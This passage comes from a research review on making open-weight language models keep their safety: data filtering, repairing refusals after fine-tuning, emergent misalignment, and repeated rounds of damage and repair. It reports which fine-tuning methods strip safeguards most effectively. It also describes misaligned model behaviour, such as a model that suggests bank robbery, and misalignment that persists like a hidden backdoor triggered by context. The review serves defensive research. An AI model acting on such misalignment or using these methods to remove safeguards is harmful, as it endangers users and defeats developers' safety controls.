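| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

Rewriting the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions and closed 8.7 points of the original 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on every dangerous document. A difference in relearning speed under one fixed attack is therefore not enough to show that missing knowledge caused the difference.

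In its introduction, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* calls the original results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model, but it later limits its conclusion to "these runs and budget". The narrower claim fits the evidence far better, because the re-test used three random orderings of the data, one optimiser (plain gradient descent) with one step size, and 293 updates, while the original attack ran to 10,000. The paper notes that other optimisers would need their own analysis.

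The comparison is also uneven because the team sped up the filtered model but never reported a sped-up unfiltered one. An attacker would look for the fastest version of whichever model they had, so the fair comparison is between the fastest version of each. That gap might be wider than 6 points, or it might disappear. With only 100 held-out questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points.

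The choice of questions may matter most. The original study excluded the 405 questions that models can answer from the options alone, but the re-test used all 1,273. If fine-tuning taught each model to answer all 405 correctly but taught it no biology, the filtered model would score about 55% overall and the unfiltered one about 61%, based on the scores that O'Brien and colleagues published for the other 868. In the re-test, the faster filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one scored 60.0%.

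The match may be a coincidence, and the re-test's results aren't reported separately for the two kinds of question. But they are compatible with a filtered model that learned more quickly how to take the test without learning any more about dangerous biology. The two studies also trained on different material, and a model can learn a subject from 24,453 papers but only a few facts from a thousand quiz questions. The re-test is a good reason to repeat the long attack with several optimisers, step sizes and rewritings. Until someone does, 10,000 steps is only the length of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, and other attackers may need fewer.

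### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering training data seems to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge, but not from becoming willing to give harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another team, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart, and it was much easier to get harmful answers from it with a prompt full of examples of such answers.

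One explanation, which other researchers had already proposed, is that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds for tendencies such as rudeness or agreeing to harmful requests, which need no special facts. Detailed science is different because it comes from a small share of documents and a model can't improvise it. Tice and colleagues got better results with conduct by adding documents in which AI systems behave well. This suggests developers may have to add good examples where removing bad ones doesn't help.

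*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that filtering whole scientific fields out of training data seems to give lasting protection, but filtering out narrower topics does not, perhaps because a few documents are enough to teach a narrow topic again. Filtering is harder still in computer security, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

The least encouraging result comes from a much larger model. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in 2025, with filters from its earlier GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the 120-billion-parameter version with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that scored about the same on general tests but had not had the same reduction. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology,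 but gpt-oss did about as well as expected from its general ability.

This is a poor result for that filter but only weak evidence about a thorough one. If a fact appears in ten documents and a developer removes half of them at random, a model can still learn it from the other five. The comparison also involves two separately developed models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed the data and kept the rest of the training almost the same. Wallace and colleagues found some reassurance in the result, because if twice as much biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more of it.

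Model size could still explain part of the difference. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may pick up dangerous knowledge from the few documents that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an open question, and in the conference version of *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) call for tests of filtering on larger and more capable models. Another open question is how well filtering works across languages. The web text for *Deep Ignorance* was in English, but large developers train on many languages and would need a filter that works in all of them.

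## Experiments on repairing safety after fine-tuning

Filtering training data can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model, but it doesn't protect the refusals that the model may lose when, for example, a hospital fine-tunes it on discharge summaries. The surest way to restore those refusals is to download the original open-weight model again, but this discards everything the model learned from fine-tuning. Researchers who work on repair therefore report both how much of the lost safety they restore and how much of the new skill the model keeps.

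### What each kind of repair needs

The most direct way to repair a damaged model is more safety training, which means fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or on pairs of answers marked as better and worse. This requires suitable data and a graphics card, but not the original weights.

Other methods edit the weights. One copies some of them back from the original model. Antidote prunes the model by setting to zero the weights that seem to contribute most to harmful answers. Safe LoRA is for models fine-tuned with LoRA, a low-compute technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. Safe LoRA compares the model's weights before and after its original safety training to find directions associated with safety, then projects the add-on onto those directions and discards the rest. In two dimensions, if the add-on moves the weights by (3, 4)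 and the safe direction is horizontal, the projection keeps (3, 0).

Q-realign makes repair part of compression, the rounding of a model's numbers that lets it run on cheaper machines.

| Repair | Original model | Data | Time for a model of about 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| More safety training | not needed | refusals, or pairs of better and worse answers | 1 to 2 minutes for a single example |
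| Restoring selected weights | needed | 256 harmful prompts, plus task data to protect the new skill | 47 to 80 minutes |
| Pruning (Antidote) | not needed | examples for locating harmful weights | 2 to 3 minutes |
| Projection (Safe LoRA) | needed, with and without safety training | none | no further training |
| Compression (Q-realign) | needed once, to train probes | harmful and harmless prompts | 40 minutes on a consumer card |

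The times come from different papers and different graphics cards, so they are only a rough guide.

### Restoring selected weights

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, start from the way a model represents a harmful request internally. They take the model's activations for the prompt's last token, two-thirds of the way through its layers, and average them over 256 harmful prompts. They call this average the "harmful direction". In the original model it goes with refusal, and fine-tuning shifts it. Their method shifts it back in rounds, each with three steps:

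1. Calculate the harmful direction in the original and the damaged model, and work out how a small change to each damaged weight would affect the match between the two.
2. Mark the weights for which a move toward the original value would improve the match. Suppose a weight was 0.50 originally and 0.62 after fine-tuning. If lowering it helps, it is a candidate. If raising it would help, the method leaves it at 0.62, because only the two existing values are allowed.
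3. Among the candidates, copy back the original values of the 0.2% with the largest effect.

Over the default 20 rounds, the method restores at most 4% of the weights.

Some of those weights may also matter to the new skill, so the method begins with five trial rounds. If the task score has dropped by less than 5% after these rounds, the method continues for up to 15 more, stopping early if the drop passes 5%. If the score has already dropped by more than 5%, the method starts over and adds a rollback to every round. The rollback runs the same calculation in reverse, using 256 harmless prompts from the modifier's own training data to compare the partly repaired model with the fine-tuned one. It then returns a fifth of the newly restored weights to their fine-tuned values.

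Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 damaged models. They fine-tuned five chat models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on five tasks, each with five amounts of harmful data mixed in, from none to 1,500 examples. On average, the repair cut the share of harmful questions that the models answered from 33.25% to 1.74% and lowered task scores by 2.9%.

Only nine of the 125 repairs needed the rollback. In a Llama 2 13B model trained to write computer commands, the rollback reduced the loss in task score from 4.5% to 2.7%, with almost no effect on safety. In a Gemma 2B model trained to detect toxic prompts, it reduced the loss from 4.8% to 1.6%, but the rate of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%.

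### Repair from a single example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired the safety of fine-tuned models by training them on one example, repeated ten times. In the example, a user asks how to bypass system security checks, and the assistant refuses in two short sentences.

The researchers found that example by searching 256 candidates for the one that best restored a damaged model's original answers to harmful requests while preserving its answers on the new task. The search requires the original model and some harmful data, but the chosen example worked on several models, so people repairing models later can skip the search.

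A single safety example has to be general to restore a model's safety almost fully. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, a Llama 2 7B model answered 95.2% of harmful requests. It still answered 16.4% after training on a refusal about malware, and 15.2% after training on a refusal to give tailored financial advice. Training on each of three general refusals reduced the rate to between 0.0% and 0.3%. Adding more safety examples made the model only slightly safer and lowered its task score.

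Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by decomposing the weight changes that a safety example calls for into simple patterns of different strengths. Each pattern's share of the change is its squared strength divided by the sum of all the squared strengths. In the four open models they analysed, the strongest 20 patterns together accounted for between 86% and 95% of the change. The patterns from one general refusal also largely overlapped with those from the whole safety set, scoring 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. One example therefore pushes the weights in much the same directions as hundreds would, and those directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training.

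They also prove that the number of training steps needed depends on how many such directions matter, not on how many weights the model has. The proof assumes that the error surface curves sharply in only a few directions and has no flat places where training could stall. In their experiments, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered their safety within ten passes over the example.

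So little training could hardly teach a model from scratch what to refuse. It probably reactivates something the harmful fine-tuning left in place, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that models relearn lost safety quickly. Like refusal training on dangerous knowledge, harmful fine-tuning seems to suppress what the model learned about refusing without erasing it.

### Repair during compression

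Many people quantise a model before running it, meaning they store its numbers with fewer bits. With 8 bits, each number must take one of 256 values, and whoever quantises the model can choose how to scale and clip the numbers before rounding. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses these choices to repair safety.

They first train a probe for each layer of the original model. A probe is a simple formula that gives a layer's activations a score *z*, positive if the prompt looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless. Fine-tuning blurs this separation. During compression, Q-realign picks the scaling and clipping to meet two goals. For harmless prompts, each layer's output should stay as close as possible to that of the uncompressed model. For harmful prompts, the method minimises

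log(1 + e^(−*z*)),

which is 3.05 when *z* is −3, 0.69 when it is 0, and 0.05 when it is 3. The penalty pushes harmful prompts back to the side where the original model refused them.

Training the probes took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and the same probes work for every model derived from the same original. Repairing a 7-billion-parameter model then took about 40 minutes and 7 GB of memory on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming. Tan and colleagues say the card could handle models of up to 30 billion parameters, though they evaluated none above 9 billion.

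### How much the repairs restore

In the table below, "before" is the original chat model, except in the last row, where it is the model fine-tuned on the same data without the harmful examples. The papers use different harmful questions and graders, so the percentages are comparable only within a paper.

| Repair | Model and fine-tuning | Harmful answers, %: before, damaged, repaired | Task score: before, damaged, repaired |
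|---|---|---|---|
| Restored weights | Llama 2 7B, spotting AI-polished abstracts, 1,500 harmful examples | 0.0, 56.4, 0.1 | 0.0, 94.3, 90.3 |
| Restored weights | Mistral 7B, detecting toxic prompts, 1,500 harmful examples | 11.7, 56.4, 14.6 | 49.8, 76.8, 76.5 |
| Single example | Llama 3.1 8B, database queries, no harmful examples | 1.5, 18.5, 0.0 | 26.4, 98.3, 98.3 |
| Single example | Llama 3.1 8B, database queries, 100 harmful examples | 1.5, 96.7, 0.0 | 26.4, 97.3, 97.1 |
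| Single example | Mistral 7B, database queries, 100 harmful examples | 23.6, 98.2, 17.0 | 12.8, 85.3, 85.3 |
| Q-realign | Llama 2 7B, general instructions, 10% harmful examples | 3.1, 44.2, 8.7 | 48.4, 48.3, 47.8 |

Q-realign regained about 36 of the 41 points lost, or 86%. The single example took Llama slightly past its starting point, with no visible loss in task performance. These are very good results, especially compared with TAR, whose resistance to modification damaged a model's arithmetic.

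Some repairs worked less well. On a second set of harmful questions, the Mistral model in the second row answered 35.5% before fine-tuning and 47.3% after the repair. Yang and colleagues also report that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters returned to its original level, but it answered 2.4% of harmful questions before the damage and between 4.3% and 5.1% after the repair.

A repair can also make a model refuse more often than it did originally. After training on only 100 harmful examples, followed by weight restoration, Mistral 7B answered 1.8% of that second set of questions, far below its original 35.5%. Yang and colleagues explain that the method also moves the model's representation of harmless prompts closer to that of harmful ones. In Gemma 2B, the similarity between the two rose from 0.83 to 0.91 on average. This is a worrying way to make a model safer, because a model that is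 worse at telling harmless requests from harmful ones may refuse both. Testing how well it writes database queries would not reveal this problem. Mistral's score on school mathematics also fell, from 40% originally to 38% after the fine-tuning and 35% after the repair.

Some repair methods did worse when researchers with a competing method re-tested them. Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless database queries, after which it answered 15.4% of harmful requests. Antidote reduced this only to 10.8% and lowered the task score from 99.4 to 92.5. Weight restoration reduced it to 2.1%, with a task score of 96.8. Their own method, which uses a single example, reduced it to 0.0% and left the task score unchanged. Yang and colleagues had found no harmful answers from the same model after fine-tuning on harmless database queries, so the amount of safety lost in such fine-tuning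 depends heavily on the training settings and the test.

Safe LoRA seems better suited to restoring safety lost by accident than to countering poisoned data. Tan and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 44.2% to 34.0% when a tenth of the training data was harmful. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that after harmless instruction training, it reduced the rate from 21.4% to zero in Llama 2 7B and from 25.5% to 11.0% in Llama 3.1 8B.

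Ordinary safety training has a mixed record too. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six fine-tuning methods for repairing the safety of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, usually restored the most safety in Llama but also reduced its general ability the most. The larger safety dataset, which covered more kinds of harm, worked better. Most attempts to damage Gemma's safety had failed, and several of the repairs then made it less safe. Repairing a model without first checking for damage can therefore make it less safe.

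### Reversing emergent misalignment

So far, "safety" has mostly meant refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o, a closed model, to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When they asked it for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank.

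For their repair experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers and counted them as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

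The researchers next trained the misaligned model on good answers, four per step. After 35 steps on secure code, only one of its answers (0.1%) was misaligned, and that answer was ambiguous. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original damage, 0.5% were misaligned. The paper gives the number of secure code examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, although 35 steps of four make 140. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, gives 30 steps and 120 examples. By any of these counts, the repair took about 2% to 3% as many examples as the damage.

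Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trace both the damage and the repair to a few internal features, patterns of activation that they could isolate and interpret. One, the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The damaging training strengthens this feature, and suppressing it while the model runs reduces the misbehaviour. The model presumably learned many characters in pretraining, and a little further training is enough to make it act like a different one.

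In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of steering to bring misaligned versions of four open-weight models back to near their baseline rates of misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening features that bad training had weakened can also re-align a model. Steering does not change the stored weights, so whoever runs the model has to apply it every time.

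### What "repaired" means

In the GPT-4o experiment, the misalignment score fell to nearly zero. On a wider set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours declined, but some had not returned to baseline after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice had mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had not stopped the model from writing insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues warn against assuming that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

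*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It found that misaligned models fine-tuned on helpful, honest and harmless examples behaved well in standard tests, but could misbehave again in contexts that resembled the original bad training data. A model misaligned by training on insecure code might answer general questions safely and still be dangerous to a programmer, the person most likely to use it. The paper compares the remaining misalignment to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when something in the prompt triggers it.

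Bach and colleagues tested whether models' safety after fine-tuning extends beyond the first few words of a reply. They supplied the opening words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The original model continued the harmful answer 47.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a model treated with Safe LoRA and 69.3% and 71.9% for two other methods meant to preserve safety. Safe LoRA had looked much better on plain harmful requests, so it had restored refusals but not the original model's modest ability to recover from a harmful opening.

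Bach and colleagues' own repair brought the rate down to 44.5%. It finds words to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does, then trains the damaged model to make those words less likely in its answers to harmful requests. This requires two reference models, one from before the original safety training and one from after it. The repair only returned the damaged model to the original model's level of safety, which was not high.

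None of these experiments shows that a repair removes knowledge. Suppose someone fine-tunes one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on thousands of virology papers and then repairs its refusals with a single example. The model may refuse questions about virology again, but it would still have learned the virology, and the advantage of filtering would be gone. Weight restoration has the same problem, because at least 96% of the weights keep their fine-tuned values. Only going back to the original model reliably removes what was learned in fine-tuning.

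Because its training data taught the model nothing dangerous, the hospital mostly needs to restore the model's refusals, provided that it also tests the model on prompts that resemble its own records. But if someone trained a copy on dangerous material, a high refusal score after repair is weak evidence that the copy is safe.

### Who has to cooperate

All of these repairs depend on someone who controls the model and wants it to be safe. For a model that anyone can download, Yang and colleagues explicitly assume that the person who fine-tunes it is benign, damages it by accident, and then applies the repair.

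Several of the papers include a malicious modifier, but only as a customer or supplier who doesn't control the final copy of the model that people use. Zhang, He and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. A customer may poison the data, but the company holds the weights and can repair them before anyone uses the model. Tan and colleagues also assume a provider that fine-tunes the model, runs it and is responsible for its output. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider a provider that repairs an untrusted model from elsewhere before offering it to the public.

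A malicious user who downloads the weights can skip any repair, even one that takes a minute, so making repairs easier leaves the repair rate *p* at zero in this case. The results with 1,000 or 1,500 harmful examples therefore show that a provider can undo severe damage, but they don't show that an open-weight model can withstand an attacker.

Even a willing repairer may lack something the method needs. The rollback, for example, requires the modifier's training data and a way to measure performance on the task. Yang and colleagues disable the rollback when the model's owner repairs a customer's model, because the owner cannot reliably tell whether the new skill has suffered. A host that repairs a stranger's derivative would have the same problem.

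The careless modifier is the most promising case for improvement. Almost anyone could run a repair that takes a minute or two, but this person doesn't know the model needs one. Q-realign suggests a way around this, because people compress models for reasons unrelated to safety. If the original developer published probes with the model's weights, and popular compression tools used them by default, the tools would repair some damaged copies without users having to ask. Given what happened to Gemma, the tools would also have to check for damage first, and the repair might not last through the next round of fine-tuning.

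## Experiments on repeated damage and repair

Most repair studies end once the model refuses harmful requests again, but people may keep modifying it. For example, a hospital could fine-tune its repaired model on new records a year later. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) notes that a provider who repairs a model may not know whether anyone will fine-tune it again with different data. The value of a repair therefore depends partly on whether the model withstands the next modification better or worse than it withstood the first.

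### Methods that damage and methods that repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues damaged models and then tried to repair them. They trained four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 390 harmful questions, using six fine-tuning methods. They then asked each model 1,900 other harmful questions and had three automatic judges vote on whether each answer was unsafe. The vote matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 200 answers.

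Four of the methods (LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3) train a small add-on to imitate example answers. The other two, DPO and ORPO, learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. To cause damage, the researchers marked the harmful answer as preferred. Usefulness in the table is the four models' average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense.

| Damage by | Llama 3.1, unsafe answers, % | Mistral, % | GLM-4, % | Gemma 2, % | Average, % | Usefulness |
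|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 53 | 25 | 2 | 29 | 74.7 |
| LoRA | 74 | 78 | 75 | 9 | 59 | 68.5 |
| QLoRA | 68 | 76 | 64 | 11 | 55 | 69.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 73 | 49 | 2 | 50 | 74.0 |
| IA3 | 52 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 36 | 74.4 |
| DPO | 41 | 60 | 43 | 23 | 42 | 75.7 |
| ORPO | 76 | 77 | 69 | 80 | 75 | 73.6 |

ORPO did the most damage on average, but only because of its results on Gemma 2. On the other three models, LoRA averaged 76% and ORPO 74%. Imitation training that changed all of Gemma's weights reached only 51%, so ORPO's greater effect on Gemma doesn't come from changing more of the model.

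DPO was usually the best method for repairing Llama, but it was a weak method for causing damage. It was also no longer the best repair method when LoRA or QLoRA had caused the damage. Other methods could reduce Llama's usefulness, as when one LoRA repair with the smaller of the two repair datasets lowered it from 77.5 to 55.8.

The difference between DPO and ORPO follows partly from what they reward. DPO tries to increase

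log [*P*(preferred) / *P*₀(preferred)] − log [*P*(rejected) / *P*₀(rejected)],

where *P*₀ is an answer's probability before training and *P* its probability now. Suppose an attacker prefers the harmful answer, and training lowers its probability from 1% to 0.5% while lowering the refusal's from 50% to 1%. The expression rises from 0 to about 3.2, which counts as progress, although the harmful answer has become less likely. ORPO also rewards the model directly for producing the preferred answer. When Zhang, Li and colleagues looked at Gemma's predictions layer by layer for one harmful question, DPO had turned an apology into hesitation, while ORPO had replaced it with harmful content.

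In repair data, by contrast, the preferred answers vary widely and need not be refusals, only safer than the rejected answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues think methods based on imitation pick up the surface wording of such answers, whereas DPO learns the contrast between better and worse ones. This is plausible, but one question about one model is little evidence for it.

### Repairing a model that is barely damaged

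After attempts to damage Gemma 2 failed, repairs using LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO made the model less safe. The researchers conclude that re-aligning a model that already has robust safeguards may compromise its safety.

A simpler explanation is that repair is itself fine-tuning, and a model that answers 2% of harmful questions can hardly become safer. Training it to imitate answers that are merely safer than the alternative may also lead it to answer questions it used to refuse. Llama's results fit this explanation, since repair sometimes made it less safe too, after damage by IA3 or DPO, the two methods that had harmed it least. Robust safeguards may therefore not be the cause, and Gemma is the only strongly safeguarded model in this part of the study.

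Gemma was also hard to repair after ORPO damaged it, and four methods helped only partly. This could mean that models that are hard to damage are also hard to repair, or just that ORPO had done unusually severe damage, taking Gemma from 2% to 80%.

### Five rounds of damage and repair

Zhang, Li and colleagues also put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of damage and repair, using ORPO for both and merging each change into the weights before making the next. With the larger repair dataset, each repair worked well, but the model became slightly harder to damage and to repair, as later rounds of damage produced fewer unsafe answers than earlier ones and later repairs left more of them. Usefulness declined modestly.

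With the smaller dataset, the first repair reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. After further rounds the rate settled at about 77%, and neither damage nor repair changed it much. A model can evidently become resistant to change while it is unsafe.

Repair worked best with the original set of 390 questions and the labels swapped, so that refusals became the preferred answers. This supports the idea that ORPO works well when the preferred answers are plain and uniform, although the repair data also covered exactly the questions used for the damage. Repair still did not simply reverse the damage, and the two scores again moved closer together.

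Huang and colleagues found that models quickly relearn both safety and misbehaviour, which suggests that repetition instead makes both damage and repair easier. Both results could hold if a model changes faster at first but ends up less changed after a full training run. Five rounds on one model with one method are not enough to tell whether this is the case.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report a more specific reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, and measured how often it gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions. The first stage made the model give misaligned answers, and 40 examples of sound advice were enough to make them much less frequent. In the third stage the model stayed aligned, as if the repair had immunised it.

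Rao and colleagues then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the repaired model became misaligned again, and most of the apparently rapid repair disappeared too. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Durability that depends on the length of the repair examples is not much use to a hospital, because its next dataset will have its own mix of lengths. The five-round experiment could have a similar flaw, since short standard refusals and full harmful answers also differ in length.

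### Safety through a series of harmless fine-tunings

A hospital's model is more likely to be fine-tuned several times on harmless data than to be attacked repeatedly. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach and colleagues trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They had already found that examples calling for large weight changes harm safety most, so they tried leaving those examples out. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over the four stages.

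| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B, % | Llama 3.1 8B, % | Qwen3 4B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random sample of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| EWC, which protects weights important for earlier tasks | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA, which keeps tasks in separate directions | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Examples calling for moderate changes | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Examples calling for the smallest changes | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

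Choosing the examples that call for the smallest changes gave the safest models, but task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with examples that call for moderate changes. This selection needs no safety data but takes about 50% more computation. Safety varied a lot between stages, and the averages don't show whether the losses built up from one task to the next. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) also treats lost safety as a kind of forgetting, and reports that continual-learning methods help preserve it on three tasks.

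These methods prevent the loss of safety, so testing them doesn't measure how durable a repair is. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closer to measuring this. It gave two models extra refusal training, using either 256 or 10,000 examples, until they answered none of the harmful requests in the test. It then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples from one of two datasets.

In all four combinations of model and dataset, the version trained on 256 extra refusals was less safe after fine-tuning than the version with none. The version trained on 10,000 was safer than the one with none in three of the four. On one dataset, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 75.4% with no extra refusals, 85.7% with 256 and 59.6% with 10,000. The models were undamaged before the extra training, so this isn't quite a test of repair. But it shows that a perfect safety score after a small amount of safety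 training is a poor guide to how safe a model will be after the next fine-tuning.

Safety was very easy to restore in the same models. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. But training on 5,000 examples had also lowered one Llama model's general knowledge score from 63.1% to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and repair raised it only to 28.1%. A hospital that checked only whether the model refused harmful requests would miss this loss of knowledge.

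The fine-tuning method also matters. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals answered 11.0% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmless examples, and 31.2% after 5,000. These rates are much lower than 59.6% and 67.6%, but the protection weakened as training continued.

### Traces that remain after repair

A repaired model can match the original on harmful requests and still differ from it elsewhere. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* compared the errors of a restored Qwen model with those of the original, example by example. The correlation reached 0.996 on harmful text but rose from 0.014 to only 0.460 on harmless text. Some of the remaining difference may come from the new skill that the repair was meant to keep.

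*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that re-alignment only partly reversed changes in how damaged models describe their own behaviour. The average score was 0.043 before damage, 0.525 after it and 0.187 after re-alignment, so repair removed about 70% of the change. It removed 83% in models damaged with false trivia but only 47% in those damaged with code, even though the trivia had done more damage.

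A repair might last longer if it covers more than the opening words of an answer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach and colleagues argue that safety training trains the first few words most strongly and leaves the pretrained model's preferences in place later in the answer. Their repair targets those preferences.

Bach and colleagues also applied the treatment to undamaged models and then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. Afterwards, the treated Llama 3.1 model answered 12.3% of harmful requests, compared with 25.3% for the untreated one. For Llama 2 the rates were 4.4% and 21.4%, and the two Qwen models also lost less safety when treated. Because the treatment works as both repair and protection, it is a promising candidate for a durable repair, but they did not fine-tune the repaired models a second time.

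### Whether resistance to damage is also resistance to repair

A simple calculation shows how the two aims could conflict. Suppose each training step moves a model a fixed share of the remaining distance toward whatever its trainer wants. A slow model moves 1% per step and a fast one 5%, and both start out fully safe. After 30 steps of damage, the slow model keeps 74% of its safety and the fast one 21%. Ten steps of repair bring them to 76% and 53%, but 100 steps bring them to 90% and more than 99%. The slow model is therefore safer only if repair is brief or absent.

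Resistance and recovery don't conflict if a safeguard slows only harmful training. SpecDef slows all fine-tuning, so it would presumably slow repair as well, and SEAM gives up recovery for resistance.

Resistance can also make adaptation harder. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a chosen subject during pretraining and tests it on medicine. With stronger suppression, the model needed more medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, but beyond a certain point, suppressing more mainly harmed general performance. The trade-off improved with model size. Slow learning is a success for a developer who uses medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but it would be a serious drawback for a hospital that wants a medical model, so the choice of subject matters as much as the strength of the suppression.

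Holling's sprayed budworm forest is an ecological example of a conflict between resistance and return. But the two are separate properties, so finding out whether they conflict in a given model requires experiments.

Few direct tests on hardened models exist. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports one that used harmless data. Its safeguard adds a layer meant to block training on harmful examples. In six combinations of model and dataset, the layer could still largely distinguish harmful from safe examples after continued harmless training. The protection can fail if some harmful examples get past the layer. The layer could also block repair, because repair data usually contains harmful requests.

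The closest comparison of resistance with repairability comes from image generators. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) took models that others had trained not to produce nudity, violence and similar content, and fine-tuned them on harmless pictures. Many of the safety methods failed. In a preliminary test of re-alignment, the most resistant method also recovered best, at 86%, against 81% and 60% for the other two. This is evidence that resistance and repairability need not conflict, but with three methods, the most resistant would also recover best a third of the time by chance.

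*When Safety Routing Breaks* provides similar evidence for language models. Llama trained on 10,000 extra refusals resisted harmless fine-tuning better than Llama trained on 256, and ten examples were enough to repair either model. However, more refusal training is a mild form of hardening, so this result may not extend to TAR or SEAM.

### The missing experiment

A proper comparison would start with five versions of one model: the original, one with extra and more varied refusals, and three with different built-in defences. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of each version on the same harmless data and another on the same harmful data. They would then repair every copy using the same number of examples and amount of computing, and repeat each copy's first fine-tuning on fresh data of the same kind.

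Besides resistance and recovery, the researchers could score durability after repair as the second loss of safety divided by the first. In the invented example, Model A's refusal rate fell from 95% to 60% and recovered to 92%. If the second fine-tuning lowered it to 64%, the loss would be 28 points instead of 35, a ratio of 0.8, so the repaired model would be somewhat more resistant than the original. A ratio above 1 would mean the repair had left the model more fragile.

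The experiment also needs undamaged copies that receive the same repair training and then the same fine-tuning, to show whether a change in durability came from the damage or from the extra safety training. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to match answer lengths, and Gemma's result is a reason to include models that barely need repair. The researchers should also test general ability and needless refusals at every stage, since a model that has stopped working can look both safe and durable.

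This design requires 575 training runs, including the undamaged copies, to cover five versions, two kinds of damage, three repair budgets and five random orderings of the data. *TamperBench* used 6,720 attempts to measure resistance alone.

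## Estimates of the cost and the consequences of removing safeguards

A safeguard's durability can be measured by how much the training needed to remove it costs. The safeguard protects a model only while that cost is more than anyone who wants to remove it is willing to pay. Computing gets cheaper every year, so the cost falls, and resistance only delays removal. How much the delay matters depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, which a developer can test before release.

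### The price of an attack and its ceiling

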